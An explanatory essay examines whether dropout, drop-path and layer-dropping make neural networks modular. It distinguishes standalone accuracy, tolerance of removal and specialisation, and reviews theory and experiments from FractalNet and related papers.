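# Does dropout-style regularisation produce modular, independently useful subnetworks?

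## What do dropout and drop-path do, and what counts as a useful part?

Dropout trains a neural network by switching off a random selection of its parts at each training step, then uses all of them after training. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) introduced it in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* to reduce overfitting, the tendency of a large network to fit accidental patterns in its training examples that do not recur in new ones. Later variants switch off larger pieces, such as whole branches or layers.

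The inventors also argued that dropout works because each part has to become useful in its own right if it can't depend on any other part being there. This argument alone doesn't show that dropout produces modular networks, meaning networks whose parts each perform an identifiable function and depend little on the rest. "Useful in its own right" can mean several things, and a network's parts can be useful in one of these senses without being useful in the others.

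### One operation at three scales

A neural network is made of units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. The units between the network's input and output are called hidden units. Training runs examples through the network, measures the error of the output and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. Many deep networks also have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so if the layer computes f(x), the next one receives f(x) + x.

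In standard dropout, each unit's output goes to zero with some drop probability p and survives with the keep probability q = 1 − p. Hinton and colleagues used p = 0.5 for hidden units and, in their best runs on handwritten digits, p = 0.2 for the input pixels. The resulting list of zeros and ones is the mask, and whatever remains of the network under a given mask is a subnetwork. Every presentation of every training example gets a new mask, and the error signal flows back only through the units that are present. A network with n units therefore contains 2ⁿ possible subnetworks, all sharing one set of weights. As Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, point out, training visits any particular one of them very rarely, if at all. (Their paper uses the letter p for the keep probability, a frequent source of confusion.)

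Drop-path applies the same idea to parallel branches. In *FractalNet*, Larsson, Maire and Shakhnarovich (2016) built a network whose branches have different depths and meet at joins, which average their inputs. Drop-path randomly discards some of a join's inputs but always keeps at least one so that a signal gets through. The local version drops inputs independently at each join, at a rate of 15% in their experiments. The global version keeps only one column, which runs from the network's input to its output. The researchers trained the network with an even mixture of the two versions.

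Layer-dropping removes whole layers at random during training. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, skipped entire residual blocks. A residual block adds f(x) to its input x, so multiplying f(x) by zero passes x unchanged to the next block. The probability of keeping a block falls linearly from 1 at the input to 0.5 at the last block, so a network of 54 blocks trains with about 40 of them on average. Their main aims were faster training and stronger error signals in early layers, rather than less co-adaptation, and they describe their subnetworks as shorter, whereas dropout's are thinner. Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019), in *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, applied layer-dropping to the Transformer, the standard architecture for language tasks, and called it LayerDrop. They wanted to extract shallower networks from a deep one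 after training.

Fan and colleagues also give the neatest description of what the methods have in common. Each method applies a mask to the network's weights and keeps it constant within chosen groups, so the choice of groups determines whether single weights, attention heads or whole layers are dropped together. Cai, Shu and colleagues (2019) use a similar framework in *Efficient and Effective Dropout for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, where a random on-off variable gates each neuron, channel, path or layer. They count stochastic depth as a kind of drop-path, and the loose naming in the literature follows the same logic. But when a layer is dropped, its input passes through unprocessed, whereas when a path is dropped at a join, another path that has processed the same input takes its place. Dropping a path therefore comes much closer to testing whether one part can do another's work.

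### Rescaling, and the full network at test time

Switching off half the inputs to a unit halves the sum it receives, on average. With every input back on after training, the sum would be twice as large as it was during training. The original fix was to multiply each unit's outgoing weights by q at test time. The usual practice now, which Fleuret calls "inverted dropout" in the lecture slides *Dropout*, is to multiply the surviving outputs by 1/q during training and leave the network unchanged at test time. With p = 0.75, and so q = 0.25, an output of 1 becomes 0 three times in four and 4 otherwise, which averages to 1. Srivastava and colleagues note that the two procedures are equivalent once the learning rate and initial weights are adjusted to match. Stochastic depth also makes its correction at test time, multiplying each block's f(x) by its survival probability. Drop-path at an averaging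 join needs no correction, because the join takes the mean of the active inputs only.

The rescaled full network stands in for an average over all the subnetworks, and in the simplest case it equals that average exactly. Baldi and Sadowski (2014), in *The Dropout Learning Algorithm*, consider a single unit that only sums its weighted inputs, with p = 0.5. Each of the n inputs is present in half of the 2ⁿ subnetworks, so it contributes half its value to the mean, and halving the weights has the same effect. If two inputs contribute 2 and 4, the four subnetworks output 0, 2, 4 and 6. Their mean is 3, which is also the full unit's output with its weights halved.

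In networks with several non-linear layers, the single rescaled network only approximates the average of the subnetworks' predictions, though apparently well. Srivastava and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by sampling k subnetworks for each test image and averaging their predictions. The average needed about 50 subnetworks to perform as well as the rescaled network, and any improvement from sampling more was well within one standard deviation.

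The accuracy that papers report for a dropout-trained network is normally that of the full network, with every unit present. It is weak evidence about any one subnetwork, because a very good network can have rather mediocre subnetworks. Hinton and colleagues observe that, in a network with one hidden layer and a softmax output (which turns scores into probabilities), the rescaled full network assigns the correct answer a higher log probability than the subnetworks do on average, unless the subnetworks all agree.

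### The original claim about co-adaptation

Hinton and colleagues use "co-adaptation" to mean that a hidden unit helps only when several particular other units are present. Srivastava and colleagues explain that ordinary training adjusts each unit given what all the others are currently doing, so some units end up correcting the mistakes of others. These corrections work on the training data but tend to fail on new data. Under dropout, a unit whose value depends on one particular partner is useless in the half of cases where that partner is missing. Larsson and colleagues argue similarly that, without drop-path, one path may serve as an anchor while another only corrects it.

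Srivastava and colleagues illustrate the idea with conspiracies. Ten plots of five people each are more likely to cause havoc than one plot that needs fifty people to play their parts. The plotters still work in groups of five, so the comparison does not imply that each unit is useful alone. On this account, dropout discourages dependence on large, specific groups, and Srivastava and colleagues write of breaking up "complex" co-adaptations rather than all of them.

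They also claim, though retellings often omit it, that units within a layer will still learn to do different things from each other. They argue by analogy with noisy communication lines, where repeating every symbol is a poor way to protect a message. Better codes spread the information so that the receiver can reconstruct it from whatever arrives. The analogy gives some support to the claim that units won't simply copy each other, even though a copy is the obvious insurance against losing a unit. It gives much weaker support to the idea that units form modules, because a code that spreads information across many symbols gives no single symbol a job of its own. They also don't measure how different the units actually were.

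Part of their evidence was lower error on new data. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, dropout in one late layer cut the error of Hinton and colleagues' network from 48.6% to 42.4%. The cleanest comparison is in the later paper, which trained one fixed architecture on MNIST with different regularisers (methods for limiting overfitting). Adding dropout cut the test error from 1.62% to 1.25% with an ordinary penalty on large weights, and from 1.35% to 1.05% with a cap on the size of each unit's incoming weights. These gains do not establish reduced co-adaptation as the cause, because averaging many networks also reduces error, and Hinton and colleagues suggested that dropout can be viewed that way too.

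The more direct evidence in both papers comes from images of hidden units' incoming weights, which show the pattern each unit responds to. In the 2012 paper, 100 randomly chosen first-layer units from a dropout network looked like pen strokes, while those from a network with ordinary training were hard to interpret. The paper concludes that this "confirms" that the dropout features are less co-adapted. The 2014 paper compares two autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their own input, each with 256 hidden units. Both reached similar reconstruction errors. The units trained with dropout seemed to detect edges, strokes and spots, while the units trained without it did not seem to detect anything meaningful individually.

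Comparing two networks with the same architecture and similar performance is a good design, but the inference drawn from how their features look is weaker. A unit with a recognisable pattern may still be useless without its neighbours, and one with an unreadable pattern may be useful alongside many different units. In the same paper, Srivastava and colleagues also applied dropout to restricted Boltzmann machines, an older type of network that learns the statistics of its inputs. The version without dropout had sharply defined, stroke-like features, while the dropout version's were coarser. If strokes are a sign of independence, dropout reduced it there. More likely, a feature's appearance is not a reliable guide to independence. Neither comparison of feature images included switching off units in both trained networks to see which one's performance fell more.

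### Three properties that come apart

The phrase "useful on its own" runs together three properties.

- **Standalone accuracy** is how well a subnetwork does the task when the rest of the network is off and nobody has retrained anything.
- **Tolerance of removal** is how little the full network loses when a part goes missing.
- **Specialisation** means that different parts carry out different functions.

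Suppose a network averages the outputs of two identical digit classifiers. Either copy alone does as well as the pair, and removing one changes nothing, provided the average is taken over the copies that remain. The network therefore fully has standalone accuracy and tolerance of removal, but no specialisation. This is pure redundancy, meaning that several parts carry the same information and one can replace another. Now suppose that an edge detector feeds a shape detector, which classifies the digit. These parts are clearly specialised, but the edge detector cannot classify a digit alone, the shape detector needs edges as input, and removing either ruins the result.

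Standalone accuracy and tolerance of removal are harder to tell apart. With only two parts, removing A leaves B alone, so both are measured by the same test. With many parts, they can differ greatly. If 1,001 units vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is right 55% of the time independently of the rest, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time. With a random 500 units removed, it is still right about 99% of the time. The network therefore tolerates losing nearly half its units, even though each unit alone is barely better than chance. The reverse can also happen. If a network has one strong path and one weak path, the strong path works well alone, but removing it leaves the network with only the weak one.

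Standard dropout trains units to be more like the voters than the copied classifiers. Several of the digit networks in the 2012 paper had hidden layers of 800 units or more. At p = 0.5, a layer of 800 keeps about 400 units on a typical training example, and almost always between 350 and 450. Training therefore rewards a unit for being useful alongside some 400 randomly chosen others, and never for being useful as the only active unit in its layer. Global drop-path differs because it does run one column with all the others off.

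### What would count as evidence

Standalone accuracy only makes sense for a subnetwork that runs all the way from input to output, such as a column, a shortened stack of layers or a random half of the units. The test is to run it with its weights unchanged, because retraining would build the ability that the test is supposed to detect. The result then needs two comparisons, both of which appear in Fan and colleagues' study of LayerDrop. Comparing it with the same kind of subnetwork cut from a network trained without dropping isolates the effect of dropping. A small network trained from scratch at the same size sets a standard for how good a network of that size can be.

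Testing whether a network tolerates removal requires ablation, which means removing or overwriting part of the trained network and recording what changes. The result depends heavily on which part is removed, because dropout at p = 0.5 trains a network to work without a random half of its units, not without a deliberately chosen group. Removing half the units from an ordinary network also roughly halves the signal reaching the next layer, so some of the damage may come from the weaker signal rather than the missing information. A fair comparison rescales the remaining units' outputs in both the dropout-trained network and the ordinary one.

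Neither kind of result shows specialisation, because the two copied classifiers would pass both tests. Evidence of specialisation has to show that removing one part harms performance on certain inputs or steps of the task, and that removing another harms performance on different ones. Redundancy can hide this difference, because if a second part can do the first part's job, ablating the first changes nothing. A null result in a robust network is therefore poor evidence that a part has no function.

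All of this requires a comparison network trained without dropping, since ordinary training can also produce robust networks and recognisable features, such as the strokes in the plain Boltzmann machine. Srivastava and colleagues advise giving a dropout network wider layers, by a factor of about 1/q, and 10 to 100 times the usual learning rate, and they report that it typically takes two to three times as long to train. Two networks that each follow best practice will therefore differ in several ways besides dropout. A wider layer has more room for duplicate units whether or not anything was dropped in training, so a study that lets width vary cannot show whether width or dropout made the network robust.

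## What does training with random omissions reward?

The co-adaptation argument describes what dropout ought to do to a network's parts. A more exact approach is to write down the quantity that training lowers and see which weights make it small. In the simplest cases, a few lines of algebra show that dropout rewards spreading one job over several units, which is closer to duplicating work than to dividing it.

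### The average loss over masks

Let L(w, m) be the loss, or measured error, of a network with weights w under the mask m. Since the mask changes with every example, training lowers the average loss over masks:

J(w) = Σ P(m) · L(w, m)

The sum runs over every possible mask, and P(m) is the probability of drawing mask m. In a layer of n units, a mask that keeps k particular units and drops the others has probability qᵏpⁿ⁻ᵏ. Baldi and Sadowski describe this as ordinary training on an enlarged dataset that pairs every training example with every subnetwork.

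J includes every subnetwork's loss but weights each by the probability of its mask, so it gives little reward for accuracy in subnetworks whose masks are rare. Even in a layer of just ten units, with p = 0.5, the masks that leave exactly one unit on have a combined probability of only about 1%.

The effect on the weights is easiest to see in a model that only adds up weighted inputs, with squared error as the loss. During training each input x_i arrives multiplied by m_i/q, where m_i is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. This multiplier has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1/q − 1, which equals p/q. The model's output therefore has a mean of Σ w_i x_i and, since the masks are independent, a variance of (p/q) Σ (w_i x_i)². The average squared distance between a random output and a fixed target y is the squared distance from the mean to y, plus the variance. So

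expected loss = (y − Σ w_i x_i)² + (p/q) Σ (w_i x_i)²

The first term is the loss of the full model with nothing dropped. The second is a penalty that grows with the size of each contribution and stays positive even when the full model is perfect.

Suppose there are two inputs, both equal to 1, and the target is also 1. With p = 0.5, the factor p/q is 1. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the target exactly, so without dropout all such solutions have the same error, zero. The table shows the squared error of three of them under each mask, with surviving inputs doubled as usual.

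| Weights | Both on | Only first on | Only second on | Both off | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, −1) | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The weights (2, −1) are an anchor with a correction, the arrangement that Larsson and colleagues worried about. Dropout penalises this arrangement by far the most. The penalty ignores the signs of the weights, but weights that partly cancel have to be larger to reach the same total. Relying on one input incurs a smaller penalty, and splitting the weight evenly between the inputs incurs the smallest, so the original argument about co-adaptation is correct on this point.

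However, the average loss under dropout is lowest when both weights are 1/3, not 0.5. Shrinking them from 0.5 to 1/3 raises the first term but lowers the penalty by more. The average loss is then 1/3, and the full model outputs 2/3 instead of 1. In this example, dropout makes the full model less accurate, but the output varies less from mask to mask.

More copies make the penalty smaller. If n identical inputs contribute equally, each supplies 1/n and the penalty at p = 0.5 is 1/n, so a hundred copies reduce it to 0.01. But if 99 of the hundred are dropped, the remaining one, doubled as usual, outputs 0.02. It carries all the information needed for the right answer, but its output is only a fiftieth of the correct value. As with the 1,001 voters, the group tolerates random removals although no unit is accurate alone. An averaging join, as in drop-path, would pass on the remaining input's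 output at full strength.

### When the parts have different information

The copies could replace each other because they carried the same thing. Now suppose that path 1 receives x₁ and path 2 receives x₂, two independent inputs that each have mean 0 and variance 1. The target is x₁ + x₂. Each path multiplies its input by the same number c, and the join averages the outputs of whichever paths survive.

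With both paths on, the output is (c/2)(x₁ + x₂), and the mean squared error is 2(1 − c/2)². With only path 1 on, the output is cx₁, and the error is (1 − c)² + 1. The 1 comes from x₂, which path 1 has no information about. Path 2 alone has the same error, by symmetry.

Training without dropping paths gives c = 2. The full network then has zero error, but each path alone has an error of 2, the same as a path that always outputs zero. If training weights the three masks equally, setting the slope of the average loss to zero gives 5c = 6, so c = 1.2. Each path's error falls to 1.04, close to the minimum of 1, and the full network's error rises to 0.32.

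Changing how often each mask comes up only moves the network along this trade-off. If training uses both paths a fraction a of the time, the best value is c = 2/(2 − a). At a = 0 each path reaches its floor of 1, and the full network's error is 0.5. Drop-path can therefore stop a path from being wildly wrong alone, but it cannot supply information that the path lacks. (In this linear example, multiplying the full network's output by 1/0.6 after training would remove its error. That works only because the output is too small by one constant factor, which a more complicated network has no reason to satisfy.)

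Suppose we change the example so that both paths receive both inputs and each learns its own two weights. Without dropping, the paths can specialise, with path 1 producing 2x₁ and path 2 producing 2x₂, or both can produce x₁ + x₂. The full network has no error in either case. With dropping, each specialist has an error of 2 when alone, while the copies have no error under any mask. The average loss is zero only if each path does the whole task. So when every path has the information and capacity to do everything, drop-path rewards making the paths' outputs the same. It doesn't constrain how each path computes its output, and different stages inside a path can still do different things.

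### Results for larger models

The penalty in the two-input example is the simplest case of a more general one. For a single linear unit, Baldi and Sadowski show that the average dropout update follows the slope of the rescaled full model's error plus a form of weight decay, a standard technique that steadily shrinks weights. The decay is adaptive, because its strength on each weight depends on the size of the corresponding input. They find it strongest at p = 0.5, whereas the factor p/q above keeps growing with p. This difference comes from a scaling convention. They leave surviving inputs unscaled during training, so their penalty contains the product pq, which peaks at 0.5.

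They extend the result to deep linear networks by following one weight w at a time. The output has the form αw + β, where α is the combined contribution of all routes through that weight and β is the contribution of the rest. The extra term in the average update is w·Var(α) + Cov(α, β), taken over masks. A weight therefore shrinks more if the contribution of the routes through it varies more from mask to mask.

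A logistic unit turns a sum into a number between 0 and 1. The output of the rescaled full unit is the normalised geometric mean of its subnetworks' outputs, which amounts to averaging their log-odds, rather than the ordinary average. If two equally likely subnetworks output 0.9 and 0.5, their odds are 9 and 1, the geometric mean of the odds is 3, and the full unit outputs 0.75 rather than 0.7. For whole networks of such units, the argument relies on a chain of approximations. Baldi and Sadowski conclude that dropout lowers each unit's variance across masks, partly by keeping weights small and partly by favouring low activity. They also concede that in deep networks the coefficient on the decay term is not obviously always positive, as it would have to be for the term to count as weight decay.

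Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, worked out the penalty for generalised linear models, a class that includes linear and logistic regression. Here the inputs are fixed features, such as the words in a document, and dropout removes features at random. The penalty turns out not to depend on the correct labels at all. For logistic regression it is approximately

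½ (p/q) Σ_i Σ_j π_i(1 − π_i) x_ij² w_j²

where π_i is the predicted probability for example i, x_ij is the value of feature j in that example, and w_j is the feature's weight. The factor π_i(1 − π_i) is close to zero when the prediction is confident, and x_ij is zero when the feature is absent. So a rare feature can have a large weight at little cost, provided that the model is confident whenever the feature appears. *Information Geometry of Dropout Training* (2022) later reached a related conclusion by a different route, tying dropout's effect to the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the data pin down each weight.

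Wager and colleagues tested the prediction with 50 useful features that were each active 4% of the time, among 1,000 useless features that were always active. They trained on 75 examples per run. On test examples where a useful feature was present, dropout had an accuracy of 0.73, against 0.66 for an ordinary penalty on squared weights. Over all test examples the difference was smaller, 0.55 against 0.53, because most of them contained little or no signal.

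In a footnote to their paper, they explain that dropout rewards rare, informative features only when these are "positively co-adapted with other features" in a way that makes predictions confident. The penalty stays low when features support the same prediction. Dropout therefore does not discourage every kind of joint reliance, and "preventing co-adaptation" is too broad a description of its effect, even in logistic regression.

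These models have no hidden units, so they cannot show how a network would distribute a job among units that it learns for itself. Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, took that step for a linear network with one hidden layer. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance, the dropout objective is the ordinary squared loss plus

(p/q) Σ_i ‖u_i‖² ‖v_i‖²

Here v_i is the vector of weights coming into hidden unit i, u_i is the vector of weights going out, and ‖·‖ is a vector's length. The product ‖u_i‖‖v_i‖ measures how strongly the unit can affect the output. At every global minimum of the objective, this product is the same for all hidden units. Mianjy and colleagues describe the result as many units of limited influence instead of a few important ones.

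The reason is the same as in the two-input example. For a fixed total, a sum of squares is smallest when the parts are equal. A network with a linear hidden layer can equalise them without changing its overall function, by mixing its hidden units into new combinations and undoing the mixing in the outgoing weights. In simulations with 80 inputs, 120 outputs and either 20 or 80 hidden units, the differences in strength between units shrank towards zero during training, and shrank faster at higher dropout rates.

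The same penalty also favours low rank, meaning that it limits the overall function to fewer independent directions. It therefore makes the units' influence more equal and the function simpler. *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization* (2019) extended the analysis to deeper linear networks, where the penalty contains a similar sum over routes from input to output, plus other terms. Neither analysis covers the non-linear units used in practical networks.

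### Fewer interactions between units

Non-linear networks can combine units in ways that addition cannot. An interaction of order k is an effect that needs k variables together, such as the product of k independent inputs with mean zero. Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2020), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, start from the observation that such a product survives a random mask only if all k inputs do, which happens with probability qᵏ. If training leaves surviving inputs unscaled, the average product shrinks by exactly that factor. At p = 0.5 a single input keeps half its average effect, a two-way product keeps a quarter and a four-way product keeps a sixteenth. (Their text gives 12.5% for the four-way product, but their formula gives 6.25%.)

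Multiplying each surviving input by 1/q restores the product's average, but the product still varies across masks, since it is zero most of the time and 1/qᵏ times its unmasked value otherwise. Its variance is (1/qᵏ − 1) times the square of the unmasked value, and for k = 1 this factor is p/q. If a model fits a target equal to the unmasked product using a single weight w, the expected loss is proportional to (1 − w)² + (1/qᵏ − 1)w². The minimum is at w = qᵏ, the same shrinkage as before. The interaction result is therefore another effect of the variance penalty, which grows steeply with the number of parts that must be present together.

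Lengerich and colleagues apply the same argument to hidden units, where k is the number of units in one layer that act jointly. Dropout weakens training updates that depend on many units at once, so the network learns high-order combinations more slowly. To test this, they trained networks on pure noise, with 1,500 examples and 25 inputs, so that any structure the networks learned was spurious. They measured the interactions by fitting decision trees of increasing depth to each network's outputs. In networks with three hidden layers of 32 units, higher dropout rates reduced the total amount of learned structure, and simpler effects made up a larger share of what remained.

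Dropout also applies this pressure to real interactions. The researchers added k random features to a set of newsgroup posts, along with a new class that was correct only when all k exceeded 0.5. The best dropout rate fell from 0.375 for k = 1 to 0.25 for k = 2 and 0.125 for k = 3. On New York bicycle-hire data, where demand depends on combinations such as the hour and the day, the best rate was zero.

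This is a different kind of dependence from the one between the anchor and its correction. The weights (2, −1) involve no interaction in this sense, because the model just adds the two contributions, and dropout penalises them only because each is large. A network could lose its high-order interactions and still contain units that offset one another.

The result on interactions comes closest of these to the ordinary idea of a module. If units in a layer contribute additively, each unit's contribution does not depend on which others are present, which is part of what "depends little on the rest" means. But the result concerns only units in the same layer, and a later layer can still depend completely on an earlier one.

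### What the penalty leaves out

All the results so far concern the average over masks, but training draws one mask at a time, and the resulting noise in the updates can affect which solution it reaches. In *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020) used controlled experiments to separate the effect of the changed objective from that of the noise. They found that both have a regularising effect, so even an exact theory of the penalty alone is incomplete.

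A harder problem is that the penalty can disappear in very wide networks. In *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime*, Chizat, Marion and Yesbay (2025) studied networks with one hidden layer of n units, each contributing 1/n of the output. They varied how the keep probability and the learning rate (the size of each training step) change with n. As n grows without limit, the penalty remains only if the learning rate shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, which they consider impractically small.

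The penalty fades as the layer widens because more units share the output. In the example with n identical inputs, it is of order 1/n at a fixed keep probability. Under the condition where the penalty survives, the expected number of active units stays finite however wide the layer becomes, so losing a few still matters. Chizat and colleagues find that, at ordinary learning rates, dropout behaves in the limit like computing the updates from the full network and then applying them to a random subset of the units.

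In that limit, no unit gets an error signal that reflects the absence of others, so nothing trains it to work without them. The network also does not need such training to withstand random removals, because it sums so many small contributions that dropping a random half and rescaling the rest barely changes the total. The proofs cover only two-layer networks with squared loss and rather smooth units, so they do not establish what happens in deep networks. They are still a reason to doubt explanations of wide networks that rely on the penalty.

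Dhayalkar (2025), in *A Combinatorial Theory of Dropout*, claims more optimistically that the number of subnetworks that generalise well grows exponentially with width. The paper treats masks as points on a graph, joins masks that differ in one place, and argues that the good subnetworks form large connected clusters with built-in redundancy. But a subnetwork counts as good if its loss on test data is close to its loss on training data, and one that gives the same useless output for every input would easily meet that definition. Even if the count is correct, it is weak evidence of standalone accuracy.

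### Does any of this imply specialisation?

Lengerich and colleagues suggest in a footnote that their result explains why dropout tends to produce "specialized" hidden units. They do not derive this, and it does not follow. Fewer interactions make it easier to say what each unit contributes, but units can avoid interacting without specialising. Two copies of the same classifier, for example, do not interact and make the same contribution.

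Equal influence does not imply specialisation either, and can work against it, as a small example using the penalty of Mianjy and colleagues shows. Suppose a linear network with two hidden units passes on two independent signals, multiplying one by 3 and the other by 1. If each unit carries one signal, their strengths are 3 and 1, and with p = 0.5 the penalty is 9 + 1 = 10. If both units carry an equal mixture of the two signals, which the output layer then separates, each has a strength of 2 and the penalty is 4 + 4 = 8. The network computes the same function either way, so dropout favours the mixture.

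With four hidden units, specialists are no longer at a disadvantage. Three units can carry the stronger signal and one the weaker, each with a strength of 1, for a penalty of 4, and four mixed units can do no better. So specialists can match the best mixture if there are enough units to share the stronger signal, but they never beat it in these examples.

In logistic regression, a rare feature incurs no penalty on examples where it is absent, but the data determine which examples those are. When training determines which units respond to which inputs, an inactive unit can increase the total penalty because other units must produce more of the output. Suppose that the correct output is 1 for two kinds of input. If a different unit handles each kind alone, the active unit must produce the whole output, and the penalty at p = 0.5 is 1 on every example. If both units respond to both kinds and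 contribute 0.5 each, the penalty is 0.5.

*Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (Mori and Mignacco, 2025) provides the most direct theoretical test. It uses a teacher-student model, in which a fixed "teacher" network labels random inputs and a "student" network learns from the labels. Both have one hidden layer, so the paper can track how closely each student unit's weights align with those of each teacher unit. The student specialises when each of its units comes to align mainly with one teacher unit. Mori and Mignacco derive equations that describe the whole course of training for very large numbers of inputs, and simulations with 50,000 inputs match these equations closely.

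Early in training the student reaches a plateau where each of its units aligns equally with all the teacher's units. Without dropout this plateau is unstable, and small differences between the student's units grow until each takes on its own part of the task. Mori and Mignacco found that, when student and teacher have equally many hidden units and the learning rate is small, the student's units specialise only if the keep probability is above a critical value. Below that value the plateau becomes stable.

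A smaller experiment in the same paper shows how dropout can still help. A student network with two hidden units learned from a teacher network with one, using noisy labels. Each student unit's weights consisted of a part aligned with the teacher and a part due to noise. With a keep probability of 0.68, the units aligned less closely with the teacher than without dropout, because each received fewer updates. But their noise was also less correlated, so more of it cancelled when the network added their outputs, and the error on new data was lower. The units' representations were more independent, as advocates of dropout often claim, even though both units were learning the same function.

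*PerNodeDrop* (Omathil, 2025) also argues that ordinary dropout suppresses useful co-adaptation along with the harmful kind. But the paper presents a competing method that is the subject of a provisional patent filing, and its general argument is much weaker evidence than the teacher-student calculation.

That calculation is also limited because it fixes every output weight at 1, uses fresh data at every step and assumes hidden layers that are small compared with the number of inputs. Its threshold for specialisation applies to small learning rates and matched numbers of units. In a much wider layer, a random half of the units would usually include several copies of each specialist, so specialising would add little error. The data, the architecture and the rest of the training procedure, rather than dropout, might then determine the division of labour. None of these theories gives a reason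 to expect dropout alone to create that division.

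## Do parallel paths trained with drop-path work on their own?

In the linear example with two paths, drop-path rewarded each path for doing the whole task whenever both paths received the whole input. FractalNet, the network for which Larsson and colleagues developed drop-path, meets that condition because all its columns process the same image for the same classifier. Its columns work on their own, and the deepest often comes within a percentage point of the full network. This result is less surprising given that training ran every column alone many thousands of times.

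### How FractalNet is built

A short rule, applied repeatedly, generates the network's layout. It starts from one convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image:

f₁(z) = conv(z)

Each expansion runs two copies of the current design in sequence, places one new convolutional layer beside them and joins the results:

fₙ₊₁(z) = fₙ(fₙ(z)) ⊕ conv(z)

The copies repeat the layout but have their own weights. The symbol ⊕ stands for an averaging join. Applying the rule once gives two columns, with two layers and one layer. Applying it again gives three columns, with four, two and one. For small images, the researchers stack five such blocks and shrink the image after each, so a three-column network has columns of 20, 10 and 5 layers. All the columns share one softmax layer at the end.

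Inside a three-column block, the deepest and middle columns also join halfway through, and all three join at the end. In the full network, the middle column's second layer therefore receives the average of two columns' outputs. When the middle column runs alone, that layer receives only the column's own output, so a column that works well in the full network could easily fail by itself.

FractalNet has no residual connections, so its architecture doesn't assign one column to carry the main signal and another to correct it. Training could still produce that arrangement, and drop-path is meant to prevent this.

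### Practice at working alone

Larsson and colleagues drew a new subnetwork for every mini-batch, the small group of examples used in one training step. Half came from local drop-path, with a 15% drop rate, and half from global drop-path, which runs one column alone. They also applied ordinary dropout, at rates rising from zero in the first block to 40% in the last.

Local sampling, one of the two kinds of drop-path, trains the network to tolerate missing inputs. It almost never runs the deepest of the three columns alone, because ten joins in a row would have to discard every other input, and the chance of that is less than one in a trillion. The deepest column therefore gets nearly all of its training as a standalone network from global sampling. If global sampling selects the three columns equally often, each one is the entire network in one mini-batch out of six.

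On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the three-column network had an error of 35.34% without drop-path or dropout. With both, the error fell to 28.20%, and the deepest column alone had an error of 29.05%. On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, the deepest column's error was 7.27%, slightly lower than the full network's 7.33%.

Larsson and colleagues credit the seven-point improvement on CIFAR-100 to drop-path, but their table adds drop-path and dropout together, so the effect of drop-path alone can't be determined from it. The improvement also depends on having few training images. When the researchers added shifted and mirrored copies of the images, the error was 23.30% without the two methods and 23.73% with them. The deepest column on its own still had an error of only 24.32% in that case, so it can be accurate alone even when drop-path doesn't improve the full network.

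### Columns against ordinary networks

A second experiment compared the columns with plain networks of the same depth, each trained by itself. It used four columns, much narrower layers and augmented training images, so its error rates are not comparable with those above.

| Depth | Plain network | Column from the fractal network |
|---|---|---|
| 5 layers | 36.62% | 37.23% |
| 10 layers | 32.47% | 32.85% |
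| 20 layers | 31.31% | 31.31% |
| 40 layers | 38.84% | 31.75% |

The full fractal network had an error of 27.40%. Up to 20 layers, the columns are about as good as plain networks, and the small differences probably mean little. A fractal network with only one column has the same design as the plain five-layer network, yet the paper lists an error of 37.32% for the first and 36.62% for the second. If the training was the same too, chance alone can change the error by more than any of the gaps in the first three rows.

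This is good evidence that the columns are accurate on their own, because nobody retrained them after cutting them out, and each had to match a network trained entirely for the task. Their accuracy is also useful in practice, since a device can take a quick answer from a shallow column and, if there is time, a better one from a deeper column.

A single column was a worse substitute for the whole in the narrow network, where the best column was almost four points worse than the full network. In the wider network, the gap was under one point. The 40-layer column and the full network had nearly the same loss on the training images, 0.016 and 0.015, so the other columns mainly helped with new images.

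Larsson and colleagues give no single-column score for a network trained without drop-path, or for one trained with local sampling only, so their results don't isolate the effect of drop-path. Columns from an ordinary fractal network might well fail alone, because they would never have received their own unmixed signals, but the paper doesn't establish this. Global sampling trains each column directly as a complete classifier, so the columns' success on their own doesn't show that random omission in general produces independent subnetworks.

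In *Deep Convolutional Neural Network Design Patterns*, Smith and Topin (2016) offer some indirect evidence about the arrangement drop-path is meant to prevent, in which one path acts as an anchor and others correct it. They deliberately set up this arrangement in a network of several fractal modules by training the branches one after another and freezing each once trained, so that the next would learn a small correction to it. The network reached 68.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100, against 73.1% for the same layout without staged training. Smith and Topin call the work preliminary, and they did not test any branch alone. Training in stages also changes much more than the degree of co-adaptation.

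The column scores also don't show that the columns specialise. Every column sorts the same images into the same 100 categories, as the two copied classifiers did in the first section's example. The columns can't be exact copies, since averaging identical outputs would not have improved on the best column. But columns can make different mistakes without specialising in different categories. Larsson and colleagues report no test of whether removing different columns reduces accuracy on different categories.

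### Why the deepest column learned at all

Only the 40-layer column clearly beat a plain network of the same depth. Larsson and colleagues tracked each column's loss during training and found that the 40-layer column improved slowly at first. It began to improve quickly after about 25 epochs (passes through the training data), when the 20-layer column's loss was stabilising. The plain 40-layer network had a similar plateau at the start but never began to improve quickly.

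Their explanation is that the shallower column acts as a teacher. The two columns meet after every second layer of the deeper one. Once the network relies on the shallower column's signal at a join, dropping that signal leaves the deeper column to supply a replacement. It has two layers in which to reproduce what its neighbour does in one, which is a much smaller problem than learning a 40-layer classifier from scratch. (They also cite the finished column, which performs well with no others running, against the view that very deep networks succeed by behaving like ensembles.)

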